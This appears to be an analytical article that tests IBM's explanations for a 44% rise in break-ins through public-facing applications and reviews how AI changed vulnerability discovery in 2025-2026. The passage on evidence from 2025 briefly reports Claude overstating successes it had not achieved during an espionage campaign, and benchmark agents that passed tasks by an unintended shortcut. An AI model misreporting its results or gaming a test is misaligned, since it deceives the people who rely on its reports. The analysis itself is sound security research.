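IBM's main evidence on misconfigurations comes from its penetration tests, in which faulty access controls were the most common way in. IBM also reports three recurring problems in both its tests and its incident response work: weak authentication, poor management of vulnerabilities, and incomplete logging, which makes it harder to discover how an attacker got in.

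Penetration testers work within limits agreed with the client and may avoid an exploit that could crash a live system. A misconfiguration gives them a safer way in. Criminals don't have to be so careful, so they may use a different mix of methods. IBM doesn't publish the number of tests or the share in which access controls failed. Network World's *AI creates security challenges, but basic system flaws are more problematic* (2026) reported misconfigurations as a primary entry point for attackers without mentioning penetration tests, which makes the evidence about real break-ins look stronger than it is.

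### What IBM recommends and what it sells

IBM makes seven recommendations in the index. Only two deal directly with the ways in described above.

| IBM's recommendation, in its order | Effect on the ways in |
|---|---|
| Prepare for AI-accelerated attacks with AI-driven security | Mainly helps to detect intruders |
| Monitor the accounts of people and machines with AI | Limits what an intruder can do with an account |
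| Build identity checks into applications | Closes missing login checks |
| Test and hunt for vulnerabilities | Finds flaws, missing patches and wrong settings |
| Secure AI platforms | Helps where the exposed application is an AI system |
| Map what outsiders can see of the company | Can reveal exposed or forgotten systems |
| Protect data | Limits the loss after a break-in |

Most of the basic measures are in the middle of the list of recommendations. The fourth includes looking for missing patches, insecure default settings and misconfigurations, and a firm's own staff can do much of this work with the tools they already have. The first calls for "end-to-end" AI-driven security and mentions preparing for quantum computers, which would not protect an unpatched file-transfer server.

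IBM sells services for much of this. It advertises some at the end of each chapter, and it also offers penetration tests and vulnerability management, which correspond to the fourth recommendation. These services can be useful, particularly to a company without its own security staff, but a penetration test only produces a list of weaknesses that someone still has to fix.

In a shorter version for its blog, IBM kept five of the seven recommendations but dropped the one about building identity checks into applications. The omission is odd because IBM names missing authentication as a main driver of the 44% rise. IBM kept the advice to monitor accounts with AI, although that wouldn't have kept an attacker out of the furniture maker's upload page. IBM's own executive summary calls strengthening the fundamentals the most effective defence.

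### What the 56% figure measures

IBM doesn't explain how it worked out that 56% of the nearly 40,000 vulnerabilities it tracked needed no authentication, but the data probably came from severity records. A published flaw usually has a score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS, which an analyst calculates by filling in several fields. In current versions, the "privileges required" field records whether an attacker needs no account, an ordinary one or one with extensive rights. IBM could have counted the flaws marked "none".

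CVSS has a separate field, "user interaction", for whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file, and another for whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. WinRAR, a program for unpacking compressed files, had one of the ten most targeted flaws of 2025 on VulnCheck's list. An attacker doesn't need an account to exploit the flaw, but somebody has to open a malicious file on their own computer. Such a flaw can count towards the 56% even though WinRAR isn't a public-facing application.

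IBM nevertheless describes the 56% as a sign that attackers are succeeding without credentials "or even end user interaction". That would follow only if IBM had also excluded flaws like WinRAR's and checked which of the remaining flaws attackers had used, but it doesn't mention doing either.

Counting flaws one at a time can also understate the share. The SharePoint attackers combined a flaw that bypassed the login with another that let them run commands. If an analyst recorded the second flaw as requiring an account, it would fall outside the 56%, even though the attackers didn't need an account to exploit it.

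IBM also suggests that the 56% figure may reflect software makers' failure to build in security from the start. That is possible, but the figure can't be read as the share of flaws caused by missing authentication, because it also includes flaws in features that are meant to work without a login, such as a public search box.

An even larger problem is that attackers use very few of the flaws that become public, as VulnCheck's figures for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers show.

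| Flaws with 2025 numbers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40,085 | 100% |
| Exploit code or details available by year's end | 10,480 | 26% |
| Known to have been exploited by year's end | 422 | 1% |
| Linked to ransomware | 39 | 0.1% |

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a similar estimate for severe flaws. It counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 and put the exploitation rate at 0.8%.

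If 56% of about 40,000 flaws could be exploited without a login, that group contained roughly 22,400 flaws. Even if it included all 422 exploited flaws, more than 98% had no known exploitation by the end of the year. The calculation combines two companies' lists, but the lists are close enough in size for the result to hold.

The 56% figure also doesn't show how many of the exploited flaws needed no login. That share could be 20% or 90% with little effect on the overall figure, because exploited flaws are only 1% of the total. It is probably higher than 56%, since attackers have good reason to prefer flaws that don't require an account. IBM wrote in its blog post that "many exploited vulnerabilities" needed no authentication, which is plausible, but it gave no number.

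Even a percentage of exploited flaws wouldn't show what percentage of break-ins needed no login, because some flaws lead to more break-ins than others. Two SharePoint flaws let attackers break into at least 145 organisations within days, while another exploited flaw may have had a single victim. IBM also gives no comparable percentage for 2024. If 56% of flaws needed no login that year too, the figure can't help explain the 44% rise in break-ins through public-facing applications.

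## The causes IBM gives for the rise

IBM's explanation of the 44% rise varies between documents. In its main press release, IBM wrote that the rise was "largely driven by missing authentication controls and AI-enabled vulnerability discovery". On the index's highlights page, IBM attributed the rise to supply-chain attacks and mentioned neither of those causes.

| IBM text | Causes named | Part played by AI |
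|---|---|---|
| Press releases (main, Canada, Europe) | Missing authentication controls; AI-enabled vulnerability discovery | Attackers' tool |
| Highlights page of the index | Supply-chain attacks on software development and trusted infrastructure | None |
| Executive summary of the index | More numerous and complex flaws; misconfigurations; AI adoption | New target |
| X-Force article on IBM's blog | More flaws; misconfigurations; complex combinations of software | None |
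| Article in IBM's magazine | Flaws and set-up errors, made worse by supply-chain attacks | None |

The wording also varies among IBM's press releases. The Canadian release dropped "largely", so the two causes read as the whole explanation. The European release called the discovery "AI-assisted", a more modest claim because attackers could have done the same work without AI, only more slowly. Computer Weekly was more cautious still, reporting that AI tools "may be driving this trend".

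In the executive summary, IBM names factors that "broadened the attack surface", giving attackers more places to try, but doesn't say outright that they caused the 44% rise. IBM uses similar wording in its blog article, right after the 44% figure. On the index's landing page, IBM gives no cause but puts the figure under the heading "Prepare for AI-accelerated attacks".

One break-in can have several of these causes. At the furniture maker, a faulty component from a supplier could leave the upload page without a login check, a technician could expose the page by mistake, and an attacker could find it with AI. That break-in would fit every row of the table. IBM doesn't explain how it weighed the causes, or why the main one in the press release is missing from the highlights page.

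### AI as a tool and AI as a target

IBM links AI to the rise in two different ways. In the press releases, it says attackers use AI to find weak points, while in the executive summary's passage on public-facing applications, it says companies' adoption of AI gives attackers more systems to attack.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to find the forgotten login check in the code of the furniture maker's server software, then breaks in. AI is the attacker's tool. If the firm instead puts an AI assistant on its website and someone breaks in through a flaw in the assistant, AI is the target, even if the attacker did everything by hand. Investigators would record both break-ins as the exploitation of a public-facing application. The firm could have prevented the second by not putting the assistant online, but the upload page would still have been vulnerable.

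Developers' use of AI to write software is another possible cause. Christopher Caridi of X-Force, who contributed to the index, discussed the growing number of flaws with Security Boulevard, which reported that the number will keep rising as developers rely more on AI coding tools. IBM also notes in its press release that these tools occasionally introduce unchecked code. Both statements are mainly about the future, and IBM doesn't claim that AI-written code caused the 2025 break-ins.

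If AI adoption had caused the rise, the exploited application should be an AI system in a growing number of X-Force's cases, but IBM doesn't publish that number. Its main evidence that criminals target AI is the 300,000 stolen ChatGPT logins, and a break-in with a stolen login belongs in the valid accounts category. Caridi told IBM's magazine that AI platforms may become direct targets, but that the larger risk is AI-assisted phishing and infostealers, which steal passwords.

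A separate IBM study of data breach costs provides better evidence of attacks on AI systems. More than 20% of organisations reported breaches aimed at AI models or applications, according to IBM Japan's *「2026年データ侵害のコストに関する調査レポート」日本語版を公開* (2026), the Japanese press release for the study. The main causes were in the systems around the AI. Compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) accounted for 27%, and cloud misconfigurations for another 27%. Some of those break-ins would probably count as exploitation of a public-facing application. But the study covers different victims from the index, so it can't show how many of X-Force's cases involved an AI system.

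### How many break-ins there are to explain

IBM's percentages suggest that the 40% share represents between 20 and 60 break-ins. If so, a 44% increase means X-Force saw only about 6 to 18 more than in 2024. Chance or one wave of attacks on a popular product could account for some of those.

There were so few cases that IBM could have tested its explanations by checking each case. In the invented example used earlier, break-ins through public-facing applications rose from 18 to 26. Saying that something "largely" drove this rise would mean it accounted for at least five of the eight additional break-ins.

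### Missing authentication

IBM doesn't define "missing authentication controls". The phrase could mean that developers forgot a login check, that a technician left a page open without a password, or that a company didn't require a second proof of identity at login. Not requiring a second proof helps attackers who have stolen passwords, so it can't explain a rise in the exploitation of software.

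The first two causes could explain the rise, but they are old problems. Missing authentication explains a rise only if it became more common or attackers made more use of it. Suppose 12 of 18 break-ins in the first year and 17 of 26 in the second required no login. Missing authentication would then have played a part in about two thirds of break-ins in both years, but something else would have made the total grow. If the number had instead gone from 12 to 20, these break-ins would account for the whole rise.

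In its recommendations, IBM mentions "the rise in vulnerabilities not requiring authentication". It puts their share at 56% for 2025 but gives no earlier figure for comparison. In the same chapter, IBM writes that "the underlying conditions enabling compromise remain largely unchanged". If so, missing authentication can't have caused the rise in attacks by itself.

Caridi told Security Boulevard that the lack of basic authentication suggests too many organisations neglect security when they build and install software. That may well be true, but they presumably neglected it in 2024 too, so it doesn't explain the rise either.

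### More flaws, misconfigurations and complex software

A growing number of flaws would give attackers more to exploit. IBM tracked nearly 40,000 in 2025 but doesn't give the 2024 total alongside that figure. Security Boulevard's article notes that it's unclear how much of the growth comes from weaker software and how much from researchers finding and reporting more flaws. Better reporting can also help attackers, because they can learn where to look from published flaws.

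The total number of published flaws is a poor guide, because attackers use only about 1% of them. A list of the flaws behind X-Force's cases in each year would be much more useful. IBM's explanation would gain support if the additional cases in 2025 involved many different products. If half of them involved SharePoint, a wave of attacks in one month would be the better explanation. IBM names "broad-based exploitations of exposed systems" as one of the year's biggest trends in its executive summary, which would fit such waves, but it doesn't link any of them to the 44% rise.

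The best test of whether misconfigurations contributed to the rise would be the share of X-Force's public-facing cases that involved a wrong setting rather than a faulty program, but IBM doesn't publish that share for either year. Infosecurity Magazine's *44% Surge in App Exploits as AI Speeds Up Cyber-Attacks, IBM Finds* (2026) reproduces a chart ranking the ten attack patterns that IBM's penetration testers found most often in 2025. A ranking for one year can't show whether any of them became more common, and IBM itself calls misconfigured access controls a recurring issue.

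Complexity is harder to test as a cause of the rise. A company with hundreds of connected programs could plausibly lose track of some of them. Investigators could record how often attackers exploited an application that its owner had forgotten or didn't know about, but IBM doesn't report this.

### Supply-chain attacks

On the highlights page, IBM gives supply-chain attacks as the only cause of the 44% rise. This is puzzling because they normally count as a different entry route. MITRE's catalogue has separate codes for supply-chain compromise (T1195) and attacks through public-facing applications (T1190), and IBM separates the two in its own figures. In the energy industry, IBM reports that 50% of attacks began with a public-facing application, and 17% each with a supply-chain compromise, a trusted relationship (access the victim had given another company) and phishing. Those shares could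 come from as few as six cases, with only one supply-chain compromise. Energy is also the only industry for which IBM names supply-chain compromise as an entry route, although its lists for manufacturing and finance are incomplete.

A supply-chain attack could still add to the T1190 count in a few ways. Attackers might break into a software supplier through an internet-facing server in order to reach its customers. If the supplier called X-Force, investigators would record a public-facing application. Attackers might also tamper with a component that many companies build into their websites, then break in through the hole they had made. An investigator who started from one of those websites could reasonably choose either T1190 or the supply-chain code. One break-in at a supplier could also produce cases at several customers.

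In the magazine article, IBM follows its account of the 44% rise with the attacks involving Salesloft and Drift, two linked sales platforms. The attackers got into customers' Salesforce systems with stolen Drift tokens, digital passes that let one service into another without a password. This is closer to using valid accounts or a trusted relationship than to exploiting a flaw. Nick Bradley, who manages X-Force's malware intelligence team, told the magazine that attackers can walk in "through your supplier's back door with valid credentials". That explains well why supply-chain attacks work, but such attacks would raise the count for stolen logins.

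IBM gives similar reasons for the growth in supply-chain attacks. In the press release, it attributes the growth mainly to attackers exploiting both trust between companies and the automated systems that build and publish software. It also says there that criminals have picked up techniques once reserved for governments, helped by underground forums and by AI that makes scouting and exploitation easier. In its recommendations, IBM names compromised identities, shared credentials and service connections with too much access.

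The near-fourfold rise in major supply-chain compromises also took place over five years, while the 44% rise took place in one. Growth by a factor of four over five years averages about 32% a year (1.32⁵ ≈ 4). Even if supply-chain attacks had caused every break-in through a public-facing application, growth at that rate couldn't have produced a 44% rise in one year unless each attack also hit more of X-Force's clients. But the five-year figure doesn't give the growth for 2025 alone, which may have been much faster or slower than the average.

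The fourfold rise in major compromises probably comes from different data as well. IBM doesn't define "major" or explain where it found these compromises. The trademark notice at the end of the index names many companies whose products or customers were involved in well-known breaches, including SolarWinds, Kaseya, MOVEit's maker Progress and Salesloft. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that IBM counted publicly known breaches as well as its own cases. If so, the fourfold rise could be accurate and still do little to explain why X-Force's clients had more break-ins.

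The explanation on the highlights page is the weakest of those IBM gives, because IBM has not published the figures needed to support it. Those figures would show how many of its cases involving public-facing applications began with an attack on a supplier in 2024, and how many did in 2025.

### AI-enabled vulnerability discovery

"AI-enabled vulnerability discovery" can mean using AI to find a flaw that nobody knew about, or to find companies that haven't fixed a known one. Computer Weekly took it in the second sense, writing that AI helps attackers find misconfigured, unprotected or vulnerable applications, and Infosecurity Magazine called it "vulnerability scanning". Security Boulevard's account is closer to the first sense and adds that attackers also use AI to produce exploits faster.

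If AI had mainly found unknown flaws, a larger share of X-Force's cases should have involved flaws without a patch. If it had mainly found neglected systems, the rise should have come from old flaws and wrong settings. IBM doesn't break down its cases this way.

IBM also does not publish a count of cases in which investigators found that the attacker had used AI to find the way in. The press release gives one concrete example of attackers using AI: North Korean IT workers, who use it to manipulate images for false identities and to translate messages on international job markets. These workers get in by being hired, so the example shows that attackers use AI but does not involve software flaws.

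IBM's press release names AI-enabled discovery of flaws as a main driver of the rise, but the index gives this cause little support. Its recommendations list phishing, malicious code and social engineering (tricking people) as things attackers speed up with AI, but not finding flaws. The closest item in the executive summary is trying out different attack paths. IBM also expects attackers to automate reconnaissance, the scouting of a target, as AI models mature. This doesn't contradict the press release, since attackers can use AI as an aid before they can hand over the whole job. Still, it is odd that IBM leaves a main driver of the rise off the index's lists.

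In IBM's defence, victims can't easily detect this cause, because server logs don't normally record how an attacker came up with a request. The victim's investigators don't normally have access to the attacker's computer or the chatbot company's records, which would hold better evidence. The lack of a count therefore doesn't show that AI played no part. X-Force also watches criminal forums, so its analysts may have good unpublished reasons for their view. There is evidence from outside IBM that attackers use AI to search for weak points, but it can't show how much of the 44% rise X-Force found came from that.

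IBM's case is most persuasive when the two causes in its press release are combined. In the release, Mark Hughes said the core issue is still that businesses are overwhelmed by flaws, but "the difference now is speed". On this view, missing login checks supply the openings, and AI helps attackers reach more of them before anyone closes them. This explains how attacks could rise even though missing login checks are nothing new, and it fits IBM's statement that AI has changed the pace of attacks but not the methods.

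For example, suppose a weakness stays open for 10 days, and each day there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds and uses it. The chance of a break-in before the repair is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1.5%, the total becomes 14%. That is an increase of almost half, close to IBM's 44%, without any new weaknesses or methods.

However, slower repairs would have the same effect. If the daily chance of a break-in stays at 1% but the company takes 15 days instead of 10 to make the repair, the total chance is again 14%.

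| Daily chance of a break-in | Days until repair | Chance of a break-in before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| 1.5% | 10 | 14% |
| 1% | 15 | 14% |

A count of break-ins can't show whether attackers got faster or defenders got slower. IBM's Canadian release lists patching delays and ageing systems among the persistent problems behind exploitation. IBM could separate the two explanations by publishing, for both years, how long each weakness had been public when attackers used it and how long clients usually took to patch. If attackers had become faster while patching times stayed the same, Hughes's explanation would look much stronger, though attackers can also speed up with ordinary scripts.

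### What IBM has said since

IBM later counted AI-enabled attacks in its August 2026 study of breach costs. One in four malicious data breaches involved an attack that used AI, up 56% on the year before, according to IBM Japan. If the 56% refers to the share of breaches, that share was about 16% a year earlier. The AI attacks in the study were mainly impersonation with deepfakes (fabricated images, video or voices) and AI-enabled malware. Neither is a way of finding flaws in internet-facing software, so the count is better evidence for IBM's broader claim that attackers use AI than for its explanation of the 44% rise.

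The same study gives some support to the idea that defenders are slow. More than half of the organisations used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to detect or contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities. IBM warned that known flaws remain unfixed even as AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit them.

IBM Japan returned to the subject at a press briefing on 13 October 2026. ASCII.jp's *「手作業での脆弱性管理はやがて破綻する」 日本IBMが示すフロンティアAI時代の自律型セキュリティ* (2026) reports an executive as saying that attacks now happen at machine speed and that defences relying on manual work can't keep up. The headline of クラウド Watch's article on the same briefing, *攻撃者もAIファーストになる時代、日本IBMの対策とは* (2026), refers to an era when attackers also put AI first.

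The evidence at the briefing was mostly about 2026 and later. IBM expected more than 66,000 flaws to be published in 2026, above an earlier forecast of 59,000. On the speed of attacks, ASCII.jp's report cites research by Palo Alto Networks, not X-Force's own cases. In some of that research, AI agents working in automated loops took about 10 hours to complete an attack process that had taken people weeks. IBM also called the April 2026 arrival of Anthropic's AI model Mythos a turning point for how companies manage vulnerabilities, though Mythos arrived too late to have contributed to break-ins in 2025.

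At the briefing, IBM presented products that find and repair flaws automatically, and it plans to work with Palo Alto Networks to offer temporary protection for unpatched software. But its first recommendation was to carry out basic measures thoroughly, starting with listing the systems a company owns and identifying which ones attackers can reach.

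## How AI speeds the search for weak points

Attackers automated much of the search for weak points long before they had AI. A language model can take over some of the work that still needed a person, such as reading code or working out why an attack failed. AI could already do some of this work in 2025, but the evidence from that year is too limited to show that it caused much of the 44% rise X-Force reported. Far more capable models arrived in 2026, too late to affect the 2025 figures.

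### Where AI can save an attacker time

Suppose a scan returns 50,000 servers, one of which belongs to the furniture maker. An ordinary scanner compares each response with a database of known products, versions and flaws. This is fast, but it can miss misconfigurations and logic flaws (mistakes in what a program allows people to do), according to research by the security-testing company Synack, reported in Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). A language model can also interpret text that isn't in any database, such as an unusual error message or the wording on an upload form, which helps the attacker decide which servers to look at first.

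The attacker then has to find the flaw. Static analysers search code for patterns that often cause trouble, and fuzzers feed a program lots of odd input until it crashes. Neither is well suited to finding the forgotten login check on the upload page, since the code looks normal and nothing crashes. Someone has to realise that the page was supposed to be private, which a model can sometimes infer from the rest of the program. Microsoft says its own AI code scanner finds flaws in greater depth than "traditional, pattern-matching static analysis", according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026).

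A published patch narrows the search for a weak point. Comparison software has long been able to list the lines a patch changed, but a person had to work out which change fixed the security problem and what had been wrong before. An AI model can quickly suggest an answer. React Server Components, which is software for building websites, had a critical flaw in December 2025. Its code was open source, so attackers could study the fix as soon as it came out, as Condon and colleagues point out.

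Attackers could already get ready-made exploits from collections such as Metasploit, which professional testers also use. These work well if the target is set up as the exploit's author expected. Otherwise the attacker has to read the error, change the code and try again, and an AI agent can repeat that cycle without tiring. Agents also benefit from older tools. In one set of tests, described below, they did much better against a common type of database flaw when they made good use of sqlmap, a program that automates such attacks.

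An attacker needs only a script to send the same attack to thousands of addresses. AI makes it easier to try many different ideas on one target. If each idea had a 5% chance of working, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real gain is smaller because copies of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons.

AI therefore helps least with well-known flaws that already have working public exploits. Many of X-Force's cases may have involved such flaws.

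### Evidence from 2025

In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini model for tasks such as researching known flaws and fixing code. It found that they had become more productive but had not gained new capabilities.

Two months later, researchers published *CVE-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. They tried three agents on vulnerable applications in an isolated environment. All the flaws were critical, with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), which uses the same tests. In the harder version, an agent had to discover the flaw by interacting with the application. In the easier version, it also received a description of the flaw, much as an attacker would after a flaw becomes public.

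The agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description and up to 25% with one. Running the tests cost less than $100. The scores were probably a little too high, because agents could pass one task by contacting a server directly when they were supposed to make the web application do it. *CyberEvolver* reports that success rates fell by 10% once that shortcut was closed.

Even a 25% success rate is useful to an attacker, because an exploit that works once can work on every server with the same flaw, and failed attempts do little to set the attacker back. But every application in the tests was known to be vulnerable, and nobody was defending it. An attacker on the open internet would spend much of their time on servers without such a flaw.

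The number of new flaws with public exploit code or details in the same year grew by 16.5% in 2025, and Condon and colleagues attribute much of this growth to AI. A lot of that code didn't work. The first supposed exploit for the React flaw never touched the faulty part of the program, yet security teams at many organisations spent time on it. Another project, presented as an exploit for the database program Redis, had 321 stars (the equivalent of likes) on the code-sharing site GitHub, although the code meant to carry out the attack was missing.

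Criminals may have good private exploits even when the public ones are poor. A third of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Criminals were evidently writing their own or buying them privately, but nobody outside those groups knows how much AI helped.

The clearest documented case from 2025 was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September and disclosed in November. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations. Claude scouted systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploit code, while people made a few important decisions. The group got into a small number of the targets. It mostly used existing open-source tools, and Claude sometimes claimed successes it hadn't had. The case fits IBM's view that AI speeds up familiar methods, but a few break-ins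 by one group can't account for a general rise.

If AI had let attackers use many more flaws in 2025, lists of exploited flaws should have grown quickly. The number of flaws VulnCheck added to its list grew by about 15%, partly because the company had started using new sources of data. The number of new flaws linked to ransomware fell by 25%, though some links will only come to light later. These figures make it less likely that AI gave attackers a large supply of new flaws that year, but it may still have helped them use familiar flaws against more victims.

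### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Those 14 equaled almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025.

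Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them on its own. Anthropic first gave it to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Mythos was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks.

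These results are much stronger than the 13% in *CVE-Bench*, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. New flaws are also harder to find in Firefox than in most company websites, because Mozilla and outside researchers have examined its code for years.

Evidence of attackers using such abilities is much scarcer. Google has confirmed one case in which attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. It was the first confirmed case of its kind, though others may have gone unnoticed.

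In November 2026 attackers began to use a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely. One group installed a backdoor that appears to have been written with AI, according to research by the security company GreyNoise described in Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The group installed the backdoor after breaking in, so it doesn't show how they learned to exploit the flaw.

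The 2026 advances make IBM's explanation more plausible for 2026, but they cannot explain why X-Force handled more such break-ins in 2025.

### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

Time-to-exploit is the time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack that uses it. If a flaw gets its CVE entry on 1 March and a decoy server first records an attack on 11 March, the gap is 10 days. The real gap is shorter if earlier attacks went unnoticed. The gap is negative if attackers used the flaw before it was published.

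In VulnCheck's data, the median time that newly exploited flaws had been public fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that it has fallen further since the summer. The full breakdown is less clear evidence than the median that attackers are getting faster.

| Time from publication to first known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
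|---|---|---|
| Before publication or on the same day | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to 1 year | 26% | 32% |
| More than 1 year | 36% | 30% |

Attackers used 38% of these flaws within a month of publication in 2025 and almost the same share, 39%, in the first half of 2026. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller part of the list. The number of published flaws grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, which gave attackers more new flaws to choose from, so the typical age of the ones they used would likely fall even if no attacker worked faster.

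Some attacks begin very soon after a flaw is published. VulnCheck published flaws in a refrigeration controller used by supermarkets, and its decoys recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the American government's database. Ullrich (2026) reports in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* that in July 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, the website software, shortly after its announcement. Neither case needed AI, because a person with a prepared scanning program can also act within hours.

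The time between a patch and the first attack was shrinking before AI agents could exploit many flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and 5 days for 2023. These averages can't be compared directly with VulnCheck's median because Mandiant left out flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. Most of the fall came before the *CVE-Bench* tests, in which the best agents failed on three quarters of the flaws even when given a description.

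The earlier fall has more ordinary explanations. Attackers can quickly scan the whole internet for one product, and researchers often publish exploit code soon after a patch. Ransomware also made speed more profitable, since the first gang to get in can demand the ransom. Part of the fall may come from better measurement, because with more decoy servers, someone notices the first attack sooner.

How long firms take to repair their systems matters as much as how fast attackers move. Among Synack's customers, the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 days in 2025, Help Net Security reported. With a 1% daily chance of a break-in, as in the earlier example, that improvement would cut the total chance of a break-in before the repair from 47% to 32%. Attackers would have to become about two thirds more active to cancel it out. Synack's customers pay for regular security testing, so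 they probably repair faster than most firms, but their figures don't support the idea that slower repairs caused the 2025 rise.

### The surge in recorded flaws

Defenders also use AI to search for flaws, and in 2026 this increased the number of known flaws. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In June, the international security association FIRST had expected about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

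Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in published flaws to AI. This is a judgement about the trend, since few of them come with a note on how they were found. VulnCheck could link only 1,061 to AI in July. FIRST also pointed to more ordinary causes, including the growth of software and organisations adding old flaws to the records.

Microsoft's monthly updates grew even faster. The company fixed 1,413 flaws in October 2026, compared with 180 in October 2025 and 1,273 in all of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). Only one of the October 2026 flaws was known to be under attack when Microsoft released the fixes. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

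Microsoft combines the 1,413 patches into a small number of updates, so companies don't have to install each one separately. But each update now changes much more code, and a company that depends on older software has to check that everything still works. Tom's Guide reports that Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch after its September updates broke something.

Attackers exploit few of these flaws. Clubic gives the exploited share as about 1.4% and calls it stable. VulnCheck calculates this percentage by dividing the number of flaws newly found to be exploited, whatever their age, by the number published in the same period, so it is not the share of 2026 flaws that attackers have used.

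| | 2025 | 2026 to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 48,174 | 100,222 |
| Flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws | 884 | 1,363 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The share of flaws that are exploited has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023, but a stable share of a rapidly growing total still means more exploited flaws. With six weeks of 2026 left, VulnCheck had already added 54% more flaws to its list than in all of 2025. It added 495 in the first half of the year and 868 in the next four and a half months, more than doubling the monthly rate.

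This changes the picture from July, when VulnCheck called the effect of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest" and found that attacks weren't keeping pace with the number of new flaws. The later additions may include some older attacks that VulnCheck learned of from new sources, so attackers' activity may not have doubled. CISA's much shorter list suggests a smaller rise. According to Hackaday, it included about 200 of the flaws numbered in 2026 by mid-November, compared with roughly 150 of those numbered in 2025 by the end of that year.

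Starting with CISA's list of known exploited flaws still greatly reduces the repair work. Krebs on Security reported that only 26 Microsoft flaws had been added to it in 2026 by the October update, out of more than 4,000 that Microsoft had fixed. But when attackers start using a flaw within hours, CISA lists it only after the first victims have been attacked.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), citing an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, reported that after seven months only 217 had been fixed, while another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers.

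Anthropic's own count of repairs is almost three times Garrity's. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws on 2 November, out of 5,087 reported. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because Garrity used only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic also counts released fixes for other reported flaws. Anthropic's count is the better measure of repairs, and it can be compared with the May figures that Coopersmith passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

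| Anthropic's figures | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of repaired flaws doubled. Some items in the backlog aren't real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, often at their request, and warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were minor.

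Human checking is the main bottleneck before a flaw is reported. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those, but the rate could be very different for the rest, especially if they reviewed the most serious ones first. Some confirmed flaws were still unreported.

KIberblick, a German website on AI that runs its own small scanning project, checks every finding before it contacts a maintainer. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This suggests that careful reports get better results, but a team can give each finding much more attention when it has 120 than when it has 38,000.

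### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers can also skip most of the slow steps, such as writing a report, waiting for a volunteer to answer and checking that a fix won't break the order system. If AI makes flaws easier for everyone to find, attackers should benefit more because they have less to do afterwards.

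Defenders have advantages in the search. Software companies have the source code of their own products, which attackers often lack, and in 2026 many of these companies got access to Mythos before the public did. One repair can also protect every customer. VulnCheck argued in July that, for now, giving defenders better models was more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

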